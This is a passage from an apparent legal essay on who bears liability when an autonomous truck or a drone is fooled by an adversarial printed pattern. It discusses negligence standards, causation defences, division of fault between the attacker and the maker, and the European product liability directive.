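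The colleague who attached the pattern is plainly liable for the injury and might go to prison. American computer crime law may also apply. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) suggest that, depending on how a court reads the statute, prosecutors could treat a sticker on a stop sign as code that somebody transmitted to damage a computer, in this case a driverless car. But the colleague probably can't pay for a lifetime of medical care, so the worker will seek compensation from the firms.

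Siva Kumar and colleagues use a hypothetical consumer drone to show why a claim against a maker is uncertain. The drone causes damage after somebody deceives its image recognition. Its maker took the model from academic researchers, converted it to different software and ran it on a commercial cloud service. They reach no firm answer about which component failed, or about whether the maker was negligent if it used the best model available, given that even the best models make mistakes an attacker can exploit. They note that courts had generally not held software vendors liable for ordinary cyberattacks under product liability, and that no industry standard existed for distinguishing careful machine learning from careless.

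Courts now have more standards and rules for judging whether a firm took reasonable care. ETSI's standard requires developers to make AI systems withstand adversarial attacks, ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity in cars, and the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be protected against manipulated inputs and poisoned data. A firm that never considered patterned clothing would find it harder to argue that this was normal practice. But none of these sets a pass mark for resisting printed patterns, so experts will still argue about what was reasonable.

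A court can find negligence even if no standard applies. In *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932, Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a truck maker that left out a cheap second sensor because its rivals did could lose a negligence case.

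The maker's other defence is that the attacker's deliberate act broke the causal link between the defect and the injury. Tesla made a milder version of this argument about McGee, citing Florida decisions that protected manufacturers from the consequences of intentional misuse. Sabotaging a vest is far worse than dropping a phone while driving, so the argument might seem stronger here.

American courts usually limit this defence by asking whether the attack was one of the dangers the precaution was supposed to prevent. If a landlord fails to fix a lock, a burglar's crime doesn't necessarily excuse the landlord, because locks are meant to keep burglars out. Printed patterns are well known, so a truck maker should expect somebody to try one. The maker would have a much better excuse if the attacker used a new method that competent testers could not have found.

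Uncertainty about whether there was an attack could also help the maker. In the earlier example, there was a 75% chance that a defect in the truck caused the accident. Suppose new evidence suggests a 40% chance that a pattern caused it instead, reducing the chances of the other causes proportionately. The chance of an ordinary defect falls to 45%, and the worker's claim fails unless the court decides that the truck should also have detected people wearing the pattern. The worker's lawyers should therefore argue from the start that the truck was defective whether or not there was an attack.

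If the claim succeeds, the amount the worker collects can depend most on the attacker's share of the fault. Suppose the injury costs $2 million and a jury puts 80% of the fault on the colleague and 20% on the truck maker. Under several liability, the truck maker pays only its $400,000 share, and the worker may never collect the rest. Some American courts have rejected this division of fault. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that businesses accused of providing too little security could not reduce their share by blaming the gunman who shot a customer in a store's car park. Florida changed the rule for commercial property in 2023, so juries in those cases must now consider the criminal's share too.

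Under the European directive, a maker's liability to an injured person is not reduced when a third party's act contributes to an injury caused by a defective product. The directive's introductory text gives the example of somebody exploiting a security weakness. If the worker can show that the truck was defective, the truck maker would owe the full 2 million euros and could then try to recover the money from the colleague. Likewise, if the truck maker had issued an update that would have defeated the pattern, but the warehouse never took the truck out of service to install it, the maker would have to pay the worker before claiming against the warehouse.
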